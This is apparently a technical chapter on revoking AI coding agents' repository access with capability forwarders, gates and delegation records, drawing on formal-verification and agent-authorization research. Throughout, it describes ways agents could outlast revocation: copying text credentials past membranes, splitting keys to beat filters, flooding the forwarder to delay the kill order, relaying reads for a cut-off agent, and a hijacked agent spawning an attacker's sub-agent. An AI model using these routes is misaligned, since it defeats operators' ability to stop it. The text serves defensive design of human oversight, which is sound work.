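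That conclusion fails in systems that accept a piece of text as proof of permission. Stefan and Mitchell show this with Tahoe-LAFS, a file system in which a capability is a web-style address containing a random string. Anyone who has the string can use the file or directory it identifies. The designers of Tahoe-LAFS claimed that read-only access was transitive, meaning a user with read-only access to a directory could get only read-only access to anything inside it.

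Stefan and Mitchell's counterexample needs two users and one file:

1. Alice can read and write a directory. Bob can only read it.
2. Alice creates a file in the directory and stores in it the string that gives read and write access to the directory.
3. Bob opens the file, as his read-only access allows, and copies the string.
4. Bob uses the string to write to the directory.

The attack worked on Tahoe-LAFS's public test network. The file system can't prevent the attack with a membrane because it can't tell a capability from other text in a file. The attack shows that this weakness, which Boebert described in 1984, affected a real system.

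Once Bob has the string, he can write without Alice's help. Alice already had write access and could have made any change he asked for, but he would have needed her each time, and she could have stopped. Alice need not be malicious, since she could have saved the string in a note to herself.

Careless storage of this kind is a familiar problem with agents' secret keys for online services, often called API keys. In Van Cutsem's lecture, an untrusted program opens `secrets.json` and prints the API key inside. Suppose the company's repository contains such a file, with a key to its payment service. The reviewer sends `agent_repo.read("secrets.json")`, and the membrane returns the contents unchanged because they are text. After the operator revokes access, the reviewer can no longer read the repository, but it still has the key, and the payment service will accept that key from any program that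 can contact the service. If the key is for the repository service itself, the reviewer can use it to bypass the membrane and regain the revoked access.

A filter that removes anything resembling a key would catch some accidental leaks, but a program on the repository's side could deliberately get a key past it by splitting the key in two or spelling it backwards. Van Cutsem's remedy is to deny the untrusted program access to the file system, so that it never reads the file. A coding agent has to read files to do its job, so the operator should keep keys out of the repository, or at least out of the part the agent can read. If the agent has already read a key, the operator has to cancel that key at the service that issued it.

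## When does revocation take effect?

Even when every reference runs through a membrane, the agents don't stop the instant the operator sends `revoke`. The order has to reach the switch, the forwarder may relay one more call, and the repository needs time to carry that call out. In the following example, which uses made-up times, the fixer requests a merge around the time the operator sends `revoke`.

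| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The operator sends `revoke` |
| 37 ms | The fixer's merge request reaches the forwarder |
| 38 ms | The forwarder reads the switch, which is still on |
| 40 ms | `revoke` arrives and turns the switch off |
| 45 ms | The forwarder relays the merge, its last call |
| 80 ms | The operator's screen shows that access is off |
| 2,045 ms | The repository finishes the merge |

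For almost two seconds, the screen shows that access is off while the fixer's merge is still running. If the operator checked the main branch then, she might find it unchanged and conclude that she had acted in time.

Let d be the time the order takes to reach the switch, g the longest gap between the forwarder's reading of the switch and its relaying of the call, and r the longest time a call takes from the relay to its end at the repository. The forwarder then relays its last call within

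d + g

of the order, and the last effect comes within

d + g + r,

unless the call sets up work for later, such as a nightly job. In the example, g is a few milliseconds and r is two seconds. An agent may be able to lengthen d by flooding the forwarder with requests, and r by choosing a slow operation.

### A stale reading of the switch

In 2008 Murray showed that the gap g can let a call through after revocation. He modelled a revocable membrane in CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. The model contains the membrane, its switch, a revoker and three other objects, Alice, Bob and Carol. These three may send any reference they hold to any object they can reach, so the result doesn't depend on predicting what they will do, which makes it useful for AI agents.

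A checking program called FDR then searched for a sequence of messages in which the membrane calls Alice, Bob or Carol again after the revoker has reported back. Murray ran the search in two settings. One represents single-threaded languages such as Caja and Joe-E (a restricted form of Java), in which only one object is active at a time. The other represents capability-based operating systems such as EROS and seL4, in which all objects run at once. FDR found no such sequence in the single-threaded setting but found one in the concurrent setting.

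Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this in 2011 with Murphi, the search program they also used to check membranes. Their sequential setting allows one message on the network at a time, and their concurrent setting allows between two and four. A counter serves as the clock and goes up by one with each message. For a forwarder F with a switch E, their rule is that there is no message m for which

sender(m) = F, E is off, and t(E) < t(m),

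where t(E) is the time the switch last changed and t(m) is the time F sent the message. In other words, a forwarder sends nothing after its switch has turned off.

Murphi found no violation in the sequential setting. In the concurrent setting, it found one with six steps, which look like this in the repository example:

1. The fixer asks the forwarder for a merge.
2. The forwarder asks the switch whether access is on.
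3. The switch answers that it is.
4. The operator sends `revoke`, and the revoker turns the switch off.
5. The operator receives a confirmation.
6. The forwarder relays the merge to the repository, relying on the answer from step 3.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It can't happen in a sequential program, because the forwarder both checks the switch and relays the call before the operator's `revoke` can run.

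An operator of AI agents should assume the concurrent setting, because her console, the agents, the forwarder and the repository are separate programs, usually on separate machines. Stefan and Mitchell also reproduced the race in E, running the target, the revoker and the forwarder as separate processes. Their attack works on the part of E that sends messages between processes, but not on the full language, in which a forwarder can read a local switch directly.

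The `make_revocable` program is therefore safe as long as all of it runs in one single-threaded process. An operator could easily lose that safety by accident. Suppose she runs ten copies of the forwarder to handle more traffic, and each copy checks the switch in a shared database before it relays a call. Each copy now has the gap between steps 3 and 6. If the copies check the switch only every 30 seconds to save time, g grows from milliseconds to half a minute.

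*Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (Murray, 2010) examines how many calls a forwarder can relay after its switch turns off. In the concurrent setting, the strict rule that a forwarder relays none failed again, but a weaker rule that each forwarder relays at most one held. Murray modelled one of a membrane's wrappers exactly and let the others do almost anything. He then used a theorem about CSP to show that checking membranes with one and two wrappers is enough to verify membranes of any size.

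This limit applies to each wrapper separately, so an agent that holds `agent_repo`, `main_w` and `fix_w` could get three more calls through. The wrapper in Murray's model handles one call at a time, but a forwarder that serves twenty requests in parallel could relay twenty stale calls. Limiting the number of calls also doesn't limit the damage, since a single call can delete a branch.

### Joining the check and the relay

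Stefan and Mitchell fixed the pattern by putting the switch and the relay into a single object, which they call a forwarding gate. The agents still hold a forwarder, but it only passes their requests to the gate. The version below uses a one-way switch instead of their toggle.

```
make_gate(target):
    enabled = true                          # private to the gate

    gate: handles one message at a time
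        on the message "revoke"
            enabled = false
        on the message "forward" (operation, arguments)
            if not enabled: refuse
            return target.operation(arguments)

    forwarder: on any message (operation, arguments)
        return gate.forward(operation, arguments)
```

The gate handles one message at a time, so it processes `revoke` either before or after the fixer's request. If `revoke` comes first, the gate refuses the request, even if the forwarder had already passed it on. If the request comes first, the gate relays it before processing `revoke`. The switch cannot change between the gate's check and the relay because the gate does nothing else in between.

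Murphi explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired pattern and found no violation. Like the search for the membrane, this covered only a small system, so it doesn't prove that the repair works for systems of every size. But the repair is simple enough that a reader can follow why it works, and the search makes an oversight in the design unlikely. The search doesn't show whether an operator's own gate actually handles one message at a time.

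The repair hardly makes revocation faster. In the example, the gate would have refused the merge when the forwarder passed it on at 45 ms. But if the fixer had sent the same request ten milliseconds earlier, the gate would have relayed it before `revoke` arrived, and the merge would still have ended about two seconds later. The benefit to the operator is that the gate relays nothing after it has confirmed her order.

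A gate that works on many requests at once needs a lock, which lets only one part of a program proceed at a time. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) wrote a caretaker with such a lock for a small concurrent language and verified it with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The caretaker holds the lock while it reads the switch, makes the call and waits for the result. The command that disables the caretaker needs the same lock, so it can't finish while a call is running. If the operator used this caretaker, her screen would show that access was off only after the merge had ended, so she could rely on that message.

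The lock also has drawbacks. All calls through the caretaker have to take turns, so the three agents would delay one another. If a call never ended, it would keep the lock forever, and the operator could never disable the caretaker. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it only shows what is true if a call ends. An agent could also cause this deliberately. For example, if the repository calls the fixer's code during a request, the fixer can keep that code from returning.

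A forwarder can avoid this by holding the lock only briefly. While it has the lock, it reads the switch and adds one to a count of running calls. It then releases the lock, relays the call, and subtracts one when the answer arrives. `revoke` holds the lock only while it turns the switch off. The operator's screen can then show at once that access is off and how many calls are still running, and show when the count reaches zero. If a call hangs, the count stays above zero, but the agents can't start new calls.

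Having each agent check whether it still has permission before it acts would make g much longer, because a language model may take several seconds to produce its next step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a similar race, in which an agent checks a file or a service's response and the contents change before the agent uses them. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing the tools involved. Combining all three lowered the rate of these vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

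Little research exists on such races. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on them. One is *Mind the Gap*, and the other found the race to be common in ten open-source browser agents. Neither paper is about revocation, but both support leaving the check to a gate made of ordinary code.

### When the order arrives late

A forwarding gate can't act on an order that hasn't reached it. Stefan and Mitchell demonstrated this with a stricter rule that leaves out the time stamps. Under this rule, no message from the forwarder may be on the network while the switch is off, even one sent earlier. Murphi found a violation in which the operator's order is the first message. While the order waits for the switch to process it, the fixer makes a request, the forwarder asks the switch, and the switch answers that access is on. The switch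 then processes the order, but the forwarder is already relaying the request.

Stefan and Mitchell classify this as a denial-of-service attack, since an agent that can delay the operator's message denies her the use of the switch. They mention that an agent could do this by flooding the network or by interfering with how the operating system shares out processor time. The repaired pattern has the same weakness.

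Murray's 2008 analysis didn't find this attack. In CSP, sending a message and receiving it are a single event, so a message can't arrive late. Murray noted that his approach had difficulty representing delayed messages.

Suppose the forwarder handles 100 requests per second and keeps the agents' requests and the operator's order in the same queue. If 6,000 requests are waiting when the operator sends `revoke`, the forwarder relays all of them first, which takes a minute. An agent could cause this backlog without malice if it is stuck in a loop and repeating a request as fast as it can, which is also a likely reason for wanting to stop it.

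Stefan and Mitchell's remedy is to combine the gate with the object that decides to revoke, so that no message has to travel between them. This would work for an automatic monitor, because a rule such as "turn off access after 50 deletions in a minute" can run inside the gate, where traffic can't delay the revocation. A human operator can't be part of the gate, so her order still has to reach it as a message.

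She therefore needs a path that the agents can't congest. The gate can accept her orders over a separate network connection and check for them before taking each new request. In the example above, `revoke` would then wait for one request instead of 6,000, which would take about 10 milliseconds. The separate connection won't help if the agents can slow down the gate, so the gate should run on a separate machine from the agents' programs, or at least have reserved processor time. Limiting how many requests each agent can have waiting would also keep the queue short.

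The operator should assume that access is still on until she receives confirmation, and resend the revocation order if none arrives. Resending is safe with a one-way switch because a repeated order can't turn access back on. If no order gets through, access still ends at the deadline built into the forwarder.

### Calls already under way

The switch doesn't affect calls that the gate has already relayed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly notes that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that only the service executing the request can prevent its effect. The operator has to decide in advance whether the repository should let relayed calls finish, abort them, or check the switch again just before they take effect.

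Letting calls already in progress finish requires the least from the repository. It only has to end each call within a reasonable time and report when the call has ended, so that the forwarder can keep its count. This policy suits short operations that would do more harm if they stopped halfway, such as updating the index that records where every file is. It is a poor choice for a payment or a deletion, because one call may do all the damage the operator wanted to prevent.

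For read requests, the forwarder can improve on this policy without help from the repository. The `make_revocable` program returns every answer it receives, even if the operator has emptied `link` in the meantime. If the reviewer asks for a large file just before revocation, it still gets the text. A second check before the line `return answer` would prevent this. The same check would withhold the answer to a write, so the fixer wouldn't learn whether its change had gone through. The operator will need to know this, so the forwarder should record the answer for her.

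To abort calls, the repository must identify which of its running calls came through the revoked forwarder, stop them, and undo whatever they have done so far. This is easiest for calls that are still waiting to start. The seL4 kernel's `CancelBadgedSends` operation clears messages from the queue of an endpoint, the place where a program receives calls. According to *Why is CancelBadgedSends not an invocation on an Endpoint?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, the kernel's designers expect this operation to be used by the program that manages capabilities, not the program that makes the calls. An operator would likewise want to be able to clear the fixer's waiting requests without its help.

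Calls that have started are harder to abort. A database can usually discard a half-finished change because it keeps the old data until the change is complete. If a build has already copied half of its files to the live website, aborting it means copying the old files back, and visitors may have seen the new ones. Some services offer a compensating action instead, such as a refund for a payment. But as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes, no compensating action can undo a disclosure to an outsider. If the fixer's call has already sent an email, aborting the call cannot retract the email.

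The remaining policy is to check again at the last moment. The repository finishes preparing the merge, checks whether the fixer's access is still on, and only then changes the main branch. In the imaginary timeline, it would have checked at about 2,040 ms, two seconds after the operator turned off the switch, and dropped the merge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, recommends such a check at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handoffs. Under this approach, passing the forwarder once doesn't prove that a request still has permission.

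This policy requires the most from the repository. Each operation needs a point before which nothing irreversible has happened, and the repository has to know which forwarder the call came through and where to check its status. It must also refuse the operation if it gets no answer, because otherwise an agent could get its merge through by congesting the path to the switch.

The last-moment check can also go stale. If the repository checks a switch on another machine, the operator may turn the switch off while the reply is in transit. Stefan and Mitchell's repair also works at the repository, which can keep its own copy of the switch and make the check and the change to the main branch a single step, under one lock. Once `revoke` has changed that copy, no merge from the fixer can take effect, even if the forwarder relayed it earlier. This requires the operator's order to reach the repository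 as well as the gate, and the repository's programmers to build the check into every operation that matters.

How often to check an agent's authority depends on whether a person or a program does the checking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth, for example because the user has changed the instructions. It also warns that people who are asked for approval too often get tired and grant broad permissions just to stop the questions. This warning applies only to checks that need a person, since a program can read a switch before every write. The operator can reserve her own approval for a few serious actions, such as deleting a branch, and leave the rest to the switch.

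A long operation may need a combination of these policies. Suppose the fixer asks the repository to rename a function in 400 files, one file at a time. The repository could finish the current file, so that none is left half-written, and check the switch before starting the next. The operator would then wait for one file instead of 400, but she would have to deal with a repository in which only some files use the new name.

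The operator sometimes won't know whether a call took effect. If the connection fails after the repository receives an order to abort a merge but before it answers, the merge may or may not have gone through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that later access decisions account for effects that may already have occurred. If the operator starts a new agent to finish the job, she should first check the main branch. If the call was a payment, she should count the money as spent until the payment service confirms that it wasn't.

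## What happens when the agent passes its authority on?

By the time the operator revokes the coding agent's access, the agent may have passed it to programs she doesn't know about. Revocation cuts off those programs too, because an agent that holds only a forwarder can pass on only that forwarder.

Suppose the reviewer starts a scanner, which looks for known security holes, and the fixer starts a tester, which runs the company's tests on the changed code. The delegations now form a tree:

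```
operator
└── coding agent
    ├── reviewer
    │   └── scanner
    └── fixer
        └── tester
```

If each agent passes on `agent_repo` unchanged, five programs hold the same forwarder. The operator can cut off all five with one order, but nobody can cut off only the scanner.

### One forwarder or one at each hop

Any holder of a forwarder can put another one in front of it. To `make_revocable`, a forwarder is a target like any other, so each agent can make a new forwarder for each program it delegates to:

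```
# run by the coding agent
reviewer_repo, reviewer_off = make_revocable(agent_repo)
fixer_repo, fixer_off = make_revocable(agent_repo)

# run by the reviewer
scanner_repo, scanner_off = make_revocable(reviewer_repo)

# run by the fixer
tester_repo, tester_off = make_revocable(fixer_repo)
```

A request from the tester now passes through `tester_repo`, `fixer_repo` and `agent_repo` before it reaches the repository, and any of the three can block it.

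| Arrangement | Switch | Who holds it | Who loses access | Relays their calls pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared forwarder | `off_switch` | Operator | All five agents | 1 |
| One at each hop | `off_switch` | Operator | All five agents | 1 to 3 |
| One at each hop | `reviewer_off` | Coding agent | Reviewer and scanner | 2 and 3 |
| One at each hop | `fixer_off` | Coding agent | Fixer and tester | 2 and 3 |
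| One at each hop | `scanner_off` | Reviewer | Scanner | 3 |
| One at each hop | `tester_off` | Fixer | Tester | 3 |

If the repository returns objects such as branches, each agent must make a membrane instead of a plain forwarder, but the tree stays the same.

The extra relays affect how soon a revocation takes effect. When the operator uses `off_switch`, `agent_repo` blocks even requests that have already passed through `tester_repo` and `fixer_repo`. When the fixer uses `tester_off`, a request that has just passed through `tester_repo` still reaches the repository, because the two remaining relays forward it. The switch closest to the repository therefore stops the most requests in transit.

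A forwarder at each hop can also narrow the access. If the three forwarders on the tester's route permit the sets of operations P₁, P₂ and P₃, the tester can use only

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a similar rule but has the surrounding infrastructure apply it, so no agent has to be trusted to narrow what it passes on. At each hop, the system intersects the permitted resources, actions and classes of data. It also accumulates the forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company. The operator can also limit the length of the chain.

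The weakness of separate forwarders is that the agents have to make them. An agent must decide to make one and write the code for it, when it could just pass on the reference it already holds. If the fixer gives the tester `fixer_repo`, there is no `tester_off`. If the fixer does create `tester_off`, the operator can't use it unless the fixer hands it over, and she may want to cut off the tester because she no longer trusts the fixer. She could offer a service that makes forwarders for the agents, keeps the revokers for her and records who received what. But she can't make the agents use it as long as they can send one another references directly.

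### The departing manager

A switch high in the tree also stops work that nobody wanted to stop. Karp (2022) described such a case on a capabilities mailing list, in *Question about a capability pattern*. A vice-president, Alice, delegates access to a department manager, Bob, who delegates it to his staff. When Bob leaves the company, Alice has to revoke his access. She also has to revoke every delegation he made, which locks out the department, because one of them may have gone to a "sock puppet", a false identity that Bob controls.

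Karp described a proposed solution in which Alice gives the access to a proxy and gives Bob only a capability to tell the proxy whom to delegate to. When Bob leaves, Alice revokes his access to the proxy. The staff can keep working because their access comes from the proxy and not from Bob. Karp objected that Bob could have told the proxy to delegate to his sock puppet, which would also keep its access.

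The coding agent is in Bob's position. If it has followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file, it may have started a sub-agent that works for the attacker. The operator's forwarder service would have made a forwarder for that sub-agent, just as it would for the reviewer.

Rob Meijer suggested that when Bob leaves, his delegations should pass to Alice, who then decides which to keep. Karp liked this, but John Kemp doubted it would work reliably, because several people might have to make such decisions and nothing would force them to. Karp conceded that delays are common and recalled fired employees whose badges still worked months later.

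Pierre Thierry proposed the opposite default, in which everything Bob delegates stays inside a membrane that Alice switches off when he leaves. If the legal department confirms that a recipient is, say, a real printing company, it moves that recipient's forwarder into a separate membrane that survives Bob's departure. A sock puppet therefore loses access unless someone has vouched for it, whereas under Meijer's proposal it keeps access if Alice forgets to decide.

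Karp replied that the proxy could do the same vetting before it delegates, but that the vetting is hard. Bob may have a good reason to delegate to himself, such as running a program with only some of his permissions. When he leaves, someone has to judge whether that program is a useful service or a back door. Agents make this harder because they routinely start helpers with part of their own access.

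Thierry's default suits a kill switch better because an operator in an emergency has no time to examine each sub-agent. It is also easier to recover from with software than with a department. The operator can start a new reviewer with a new forwarder in moments, although she may have to clean up any work the old one left unfinished.

Karp returned to the subject while working on requirements for a task force on authority delegated to AI agents. Karp (2026) argued in *Delegation technologies* that someone who revokes access usually has to cut off everyone downstream, because she rarely knows who they are. In the same discussion, Mark Miller and Kris Kowal, who work on a capability system called Endo, differed on this. According to Miller, Kowal emphasised revoking everything downstream, which arguably makes the interface simpler, while Miller wanted to let users choose. Kowal expected Endo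 to offer both by listing the routes to an object and letting the user delete one or all of them.

### Acting on another's behalf

Even when the operator knows which agent to cut off, cutting off only that agent may not stop it from reading the repository. Suppose the reviewer has given her `scanner_off`, and she uses it. The scanner loses its forwarder but can still send messages to the reviewer. It asks for the text of `login.py`, and the reviewer reads the file through `reviewer_repo` and sends back the text. The operator can stop this relay at the repository only by cutting off the reviewer too.

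The reviewer may simply be trying to help another agent finish its task. So cutting off a single agent works only if no agent that still has access will act on its behalf. If the operator isn't sure of that, she should revoke access higher in the tree, above every agent that might help, or block messages between those agents and the one she cut off.

The operator also can't find out from the forwarders who benefited. The reviewer didn't pass on any reference, so a record of delegations would show nothing unusual. A forwarder relays whatever arrives and has no information about who first asked for it, so a log kept at `agent_repo` would list the request as the reviewer's own. When the operator turns off `off_switch`, everyone the five agents were acting for loses access too, including a stranger who may have been emailing requests to the coding agent. But she can't learn from the switch that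 the stranger existed, or what he already has.

### Confinement

An operator can prevent some unwanted sharing by confinement, which means setting up a group of programs in advance so that none of them can pass authority to anyone outside the group. Miller and colleagues argue that the system can withhold the ability to exchange references, since a program can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. Critics of capabilities long believed confinement was impossible. An influential paper on Java security, which Miller and colleagues cite, objected that two programs able to exchange references can share their access without the system's involvement, and called this a fundamental flaw.

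The group is therefore confined only if it has no references to the outside when it starts work and nobody gives it one later. KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, had a mechanism called a factory for creating confined programs. Even the critic Paul Karger acknowledged in 1988 that the mechanism worked.

The system must also keep references separate from data, or Boebert's attack through shared memory would succeed. Miller and colleagues repair his example by splitting the permissions, so that a program may read another group's data but may not read or write capabilities across the boundary. Credentials that an agent holds as text can't be separated from data in this way.

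A coding agent can work to some extent under these conditions. The operator could run all five agents on a machine connected only to the forwarder, the language model and her own console. None of them could then pass `agent_repo` to a program elsewhere.

Confinement limits who can hold the forwarder, but a confined agent could still use it on behalf of someone outside. An outsider who is allowed to comment in the repository could post a request to the fixer, and the fixer could reply in another comment. To stop this, the operator would have to block data as well as references, but an agent that can't read or write text in the repository is of no use to her.

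### Independent grants

So far, each agent has had one route to the repository. Suppose the operator also runs a release agent, which prepares new versions of the software. The release agent holds a separate forwarder, `release_repo`, and passes it to the same tester. When the operator uses `off_switch`, `tester_repo` stops working, but the tester can still reach the repository through `release_repo`.

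Whether she wants this depends on why she revoked the access. If the coding agent had finished its task, the tester should carry on with the release. If someone has tampered with the tester, she has to find and cut both routes.

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues classified the choices in such cases in *Revocations* (2001). Their classification has three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. Cramer and Casini explain in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that it grew out of the way database systems revoked access.

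| Dimension | Options | What a plain forwarder does |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named holder loses access. Global: so does everyone who received it from that holder. | Global |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from others remain. Strong: the revoker can also remove grants made by people whose power depends on her. | Weak |
| Resilience | Delete: a new grant can restore access. Negative: a standing ban overrules new grants. | Delete |

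According to Cramer and Casini, whether revoking an employee's permissions should also revoke those he gave to colleagues depends on the reason for the revocation. If he is moving to another position, the permissions he gave should usually stay in place, but if he has abused his access, they should be revoked too.

Forwarders alone provide a weak, global deletion, so an operator who wants anything else has to add it. For a local revocation of the fixer, she would first give the tester a new forwarder that doesn't run through `fixer_repo`. For a strong revocation of the tester, she would need the switches on all its routes, including any that the release agent made. A standing ban is the hardest to add, because a forwarder doesn't check who is calling. The gate would have to identify each agent, and a banned agent might get around this by starting a copy of itself under a new name.

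The classification also has flaws that matter for security. Cramer and Casini show that the result of a strong, global deletion can depend on timing. Suppose the operator has granted access to both the fixer and the tester, and the fixer is about to pass its access to the tester. If she revokes the fixer's access first, the tester is unaffected. If the fixer delegates first, revoking its access also removes the access the tester had directly from her. Under this rule, a hostile fixer could delegate to every agent it can reach, so revoking its access would shut them all down.

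In another of their examples, a revoker proves untrustworthy. In the 2001 scheme, strong deletions stay in force even after the person who made them loses the right to do so. Cramer and Casini would have the system reverse those deletions automatically. Automatic reversal is fair to people who wrongly lost access, but risky for a kill switch. If a monitoring program had cut off the fixer and the operator later dismissed the monitor, the fixer would get its access back at once. With one-way forwarders, the operator would have to grant access again, which gives her a chance to check whether the monitor had been right.

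### Records of derived capabilities

A system that records who derived each capability, and from which other capability, can revoke authority at a chosen point in the chain of delegation without relaying any calls. The seL4 kernel keeps such a record. It stores the capabilities itself, and programs refer to them by number, so the kernel can find every copy. Redell's owner could not find copies in a renter's memory.

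When a program copies a capability, the kernel records where the copy came from. The copy's holder can call the target directly until a program calls revoke on the

original capability. The kernel then deletes everything derived from the original but keeps the original itself. The former holders are left with no reference at all, whereas a revoked forwarder would leave them with a useless one.

However, the record can have fewer levels than the tree of agents. For most kinds of object, seL4 treats a copy of a copy as another copy of the original. If the operator copied her capability to the coding agent, and the coding agent copied it to the reviewer, both copies would appear side by side beneath hers. She could remove both at once, but the coding agent couldn't use its own copy to revoke the reviewer's. Endpoints, which programs use to receive calls, allow one more level. The coding agent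 can get around this limit by giving the reviewer a capability to a forwarder, but the reviewer's calls must then be relayed.

### Cutting one delegation

The seL4 record covers one machine with one kernel. Agents that belong to different companies need a record that each company can check for itself. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a record in which the companies sign every delegation and revocation. Each agent is a point in a graph, and each delegation is an edge, an arrow from the agent that grants access to the one that receives it. Each revocation specifies an edge rather than an agent.

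VERA's default policy is that an agent has access as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root. Let G be the graph and reach(G) the set of agents that such a path leads to. Revoking edge e should then remove the access of exactly

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

the agents that had a path before the cut and have none after it. In other words, an agent loses its access only if every path to it used e.

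Suppose the operator's company revokes the delegation from the fixer to the tester. The tester still has a path through the release agent, so T(e) is empty and nobody loses access. A system that revoked the tester and everything beneath it would disrupt the release needlessly. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation, and Zhu and Wang raise the same objection to revoking all descendants. Now suppose there is no release agent, and the tester has delegated to a specialist at another company. A system that searches only the operator's own records would cut off the tester but leave the specialist with access. This is under-revocation, which is the more dangerous error for a kill switch.

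Liu and colleagues compared these methods on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for programming agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received access from more than one other agent. They simulated 1,960 revocations. Revoking all descendants gave the right result in 35.7% of them, and stopping at the company's boundary did so in 49.0%. They selected 320 cases in which a shared agent had another valid path. VERA preserved the agent's access in all of these cases, while revoking all descendants preserved it in none.

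VERA's perfect score is little evidence that it is the right policy, because its own formula defined the right answer. The workflows were also the researchers' own, so the percentages don't show how often the errors would occur in practice. Their survey of 28 public LangGraph applications is more informative. Of the 47 graphs they extracted from the code, 31 contained a step that more than one other step could call. This suggests that sharing is common in agent software, although a shared step in code isn't necessarily a shared grant of access.

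Forwarders get much the same result without any calculation. If the fixer uses `tester_off`, the tester loses the route through the fixer but keeps the one through the release agent. The two approaches differ if the tester has given a helper a forwarder made from `tester_repo`. When the fixer's route closes, the helper loses access, even though the tester can still work through `release_repo`. Under VERA's policy, the helper keeps access, because a path still leads to it through the release agent and the tester. The forwarders' result seems safer if the helper was only there to do the fixer's work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy tied to particular paths would need a different formula.

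Forwarders also avoid an error that can occur when an operator revokes several delegations at once. Suppose she revokes both the fixer's and the release agent's delegations to the tester. Neither revocation alone would remove the tester's access, because the other path would remain. A program that worked out separately which agents each revocation cuts off, then combined the lists, would therefore leave the tester connected without a valid path. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of revocations in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. VERA avoids the problem by removing all the revoked edges together before it computes which agents remain connected. With forwarders, nobody has to compile a list, because the tester's access ends when its last route closes.

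VERA adds signed records that a service at another company can use to check which agents should have lost access, without asking a central authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, working out the answer took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signatures took about half a second. The service does this work when it receives a revocation, not at every call. But VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, and a service that hasn't received it will keep accepting the tester's requests.

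Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, an earlier design that *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes, requires parent agents to prove periodically that they are still live. When the proofs stop, the agents below lose their access after a limited delay. An operator could therefore cut off a whole branch without sending an order to each agent, but a parent's crash would also cut off agents that had done nothing wrong.

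### Authority granted and authority usable now

An operator may also want something between full access and none. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the operations that a chain of delegations allows an agent, D, from those it may use at a given moment, E(t). They calculate the latter as

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t).

Here C(t) contains the operations allowed in the current mode (normal, restricted or "jail") of the agent's branch of the workflow. K(t) contains the operations that policy allows, given the latest reports on the agent and the agents above it. Since E(t) is always a subset of D, no report can expand an agent's authority beyond the original grant.

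Suppose the tester may read and write, and a monitor reports that the coding agent, two steps above it, has taken in a suspicious instruction. The policy could then refuse the tester's writes but still allow its reads, even though the tester's credentials are valid and it has done nothing wrong. The system also refuses writes if the report on the coding agent is missing or too old, and allows them again if a later report clears the coding agent. The mechanism is therefore more like a forwarder's pause flag than a one-way revoker.

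Khan and Syed also consider problems that spread from an agent to the one that delegated to it. Suppose the tester reads a malicious file and reports a false result to the fixer. Using `tester_off` would stop the tester, but the fixer would still act on the false result. In Agent-ZTA, a report about the tester also triggers a reassessment of the fixer's work on that task. The system can put the whole branch in jail, where its agents might be allowed to read diagnostic files but not to write, publish or delegate. The fixer's unrelated tasks continue.

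Each decision applies to one path, so the tester's work for the release agent can continue while its work for the fixer is in jail. With forwarders alone, the tester could send the fixer's changes through `release_repo`. Agent-ZTA prevents this by using trusted records, not the agent, to determine which path a request belongs to. Such records would be difficult to keep in practice, because the system would have to identify which task a language model is working on when the model makes a request.

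Khan and Syed support the model with definitions and worked examples but no measurements. The model depends on a monitor to detect problems and a policy that specifies which agents matter to which operations. If the policy is too broad, one suspicious file could halt legitimate work across the tree, and if it is too narrow, a compromised agent's descendants would keep writing. An operator could use such restrictions while she investigates, but she would still need `off_switch` for problems the monitor misses.

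## How does revocation work across networks and with tokens?

The agents and the repository often run on different machines, some of which may belong to other companies. A forwarder can still relay the agents' calls if it can receive them over a network. Many online services accept signed tokens instead. An agent can present a token directly to the service, and the token may keep working after the operator decides to end access.

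Goblins, a programming system from the Spritely Institute, shows how a forwarder works between machines. The institute's paper *The Heart of Spritely* explains that every object in Goblins belongs to a vat, a loop that processes messages one at a time. Objects in the same vat can call each other and get an answer immediately. To reach an object in another vat, whether nearby or on a distant machine, a program sends a message and receives a promise, which later delivers the answer or an error.

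These messages travel between machines over the Object-Capability Network (OCapN), a set of protocols. According to the Spritely Institute, OCapN's core protocol originated in E, the language in which Miller and Shapiro wrote their forwarder. The fixer can hold a reference to a forwarder on the repository's machine and use it much like a local one.

### One forwarder per recipient

In the Spritely Institute's example, Lauren runs a local newspaper and wants Robert to help manage its website, so she gives him a forwarder that records every call under his name. The version below adapts her program to the repository and replaces its reversible switch with a one-way one.

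```
make_logged_forwarder(name, target, log):
    revoked = false

    forwarder: on any message (operation, arguments)
        if revoked: refuse
        log.add(name, operation, arguments)
        return target.operation(arguments)

    revoker: on the message "revoke"
        revoked = true

    return forwarder, revoker
```

The operator runs this program once for each of the three agents, using a different name each time but the same log. If she finds an unwanted change, she can look up which forwarder relayed it and use the matching revoker.

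As with any forwarder, the log can't show on whose behalf a call was made. When a teacher publishes a pupil's article with a tool that Robert built on his forwarder, Lauren's log records the call under Robert's name, not the teacher's. Lauren accepts this because she holds Robert responsible for whatever others do through his forwarder.

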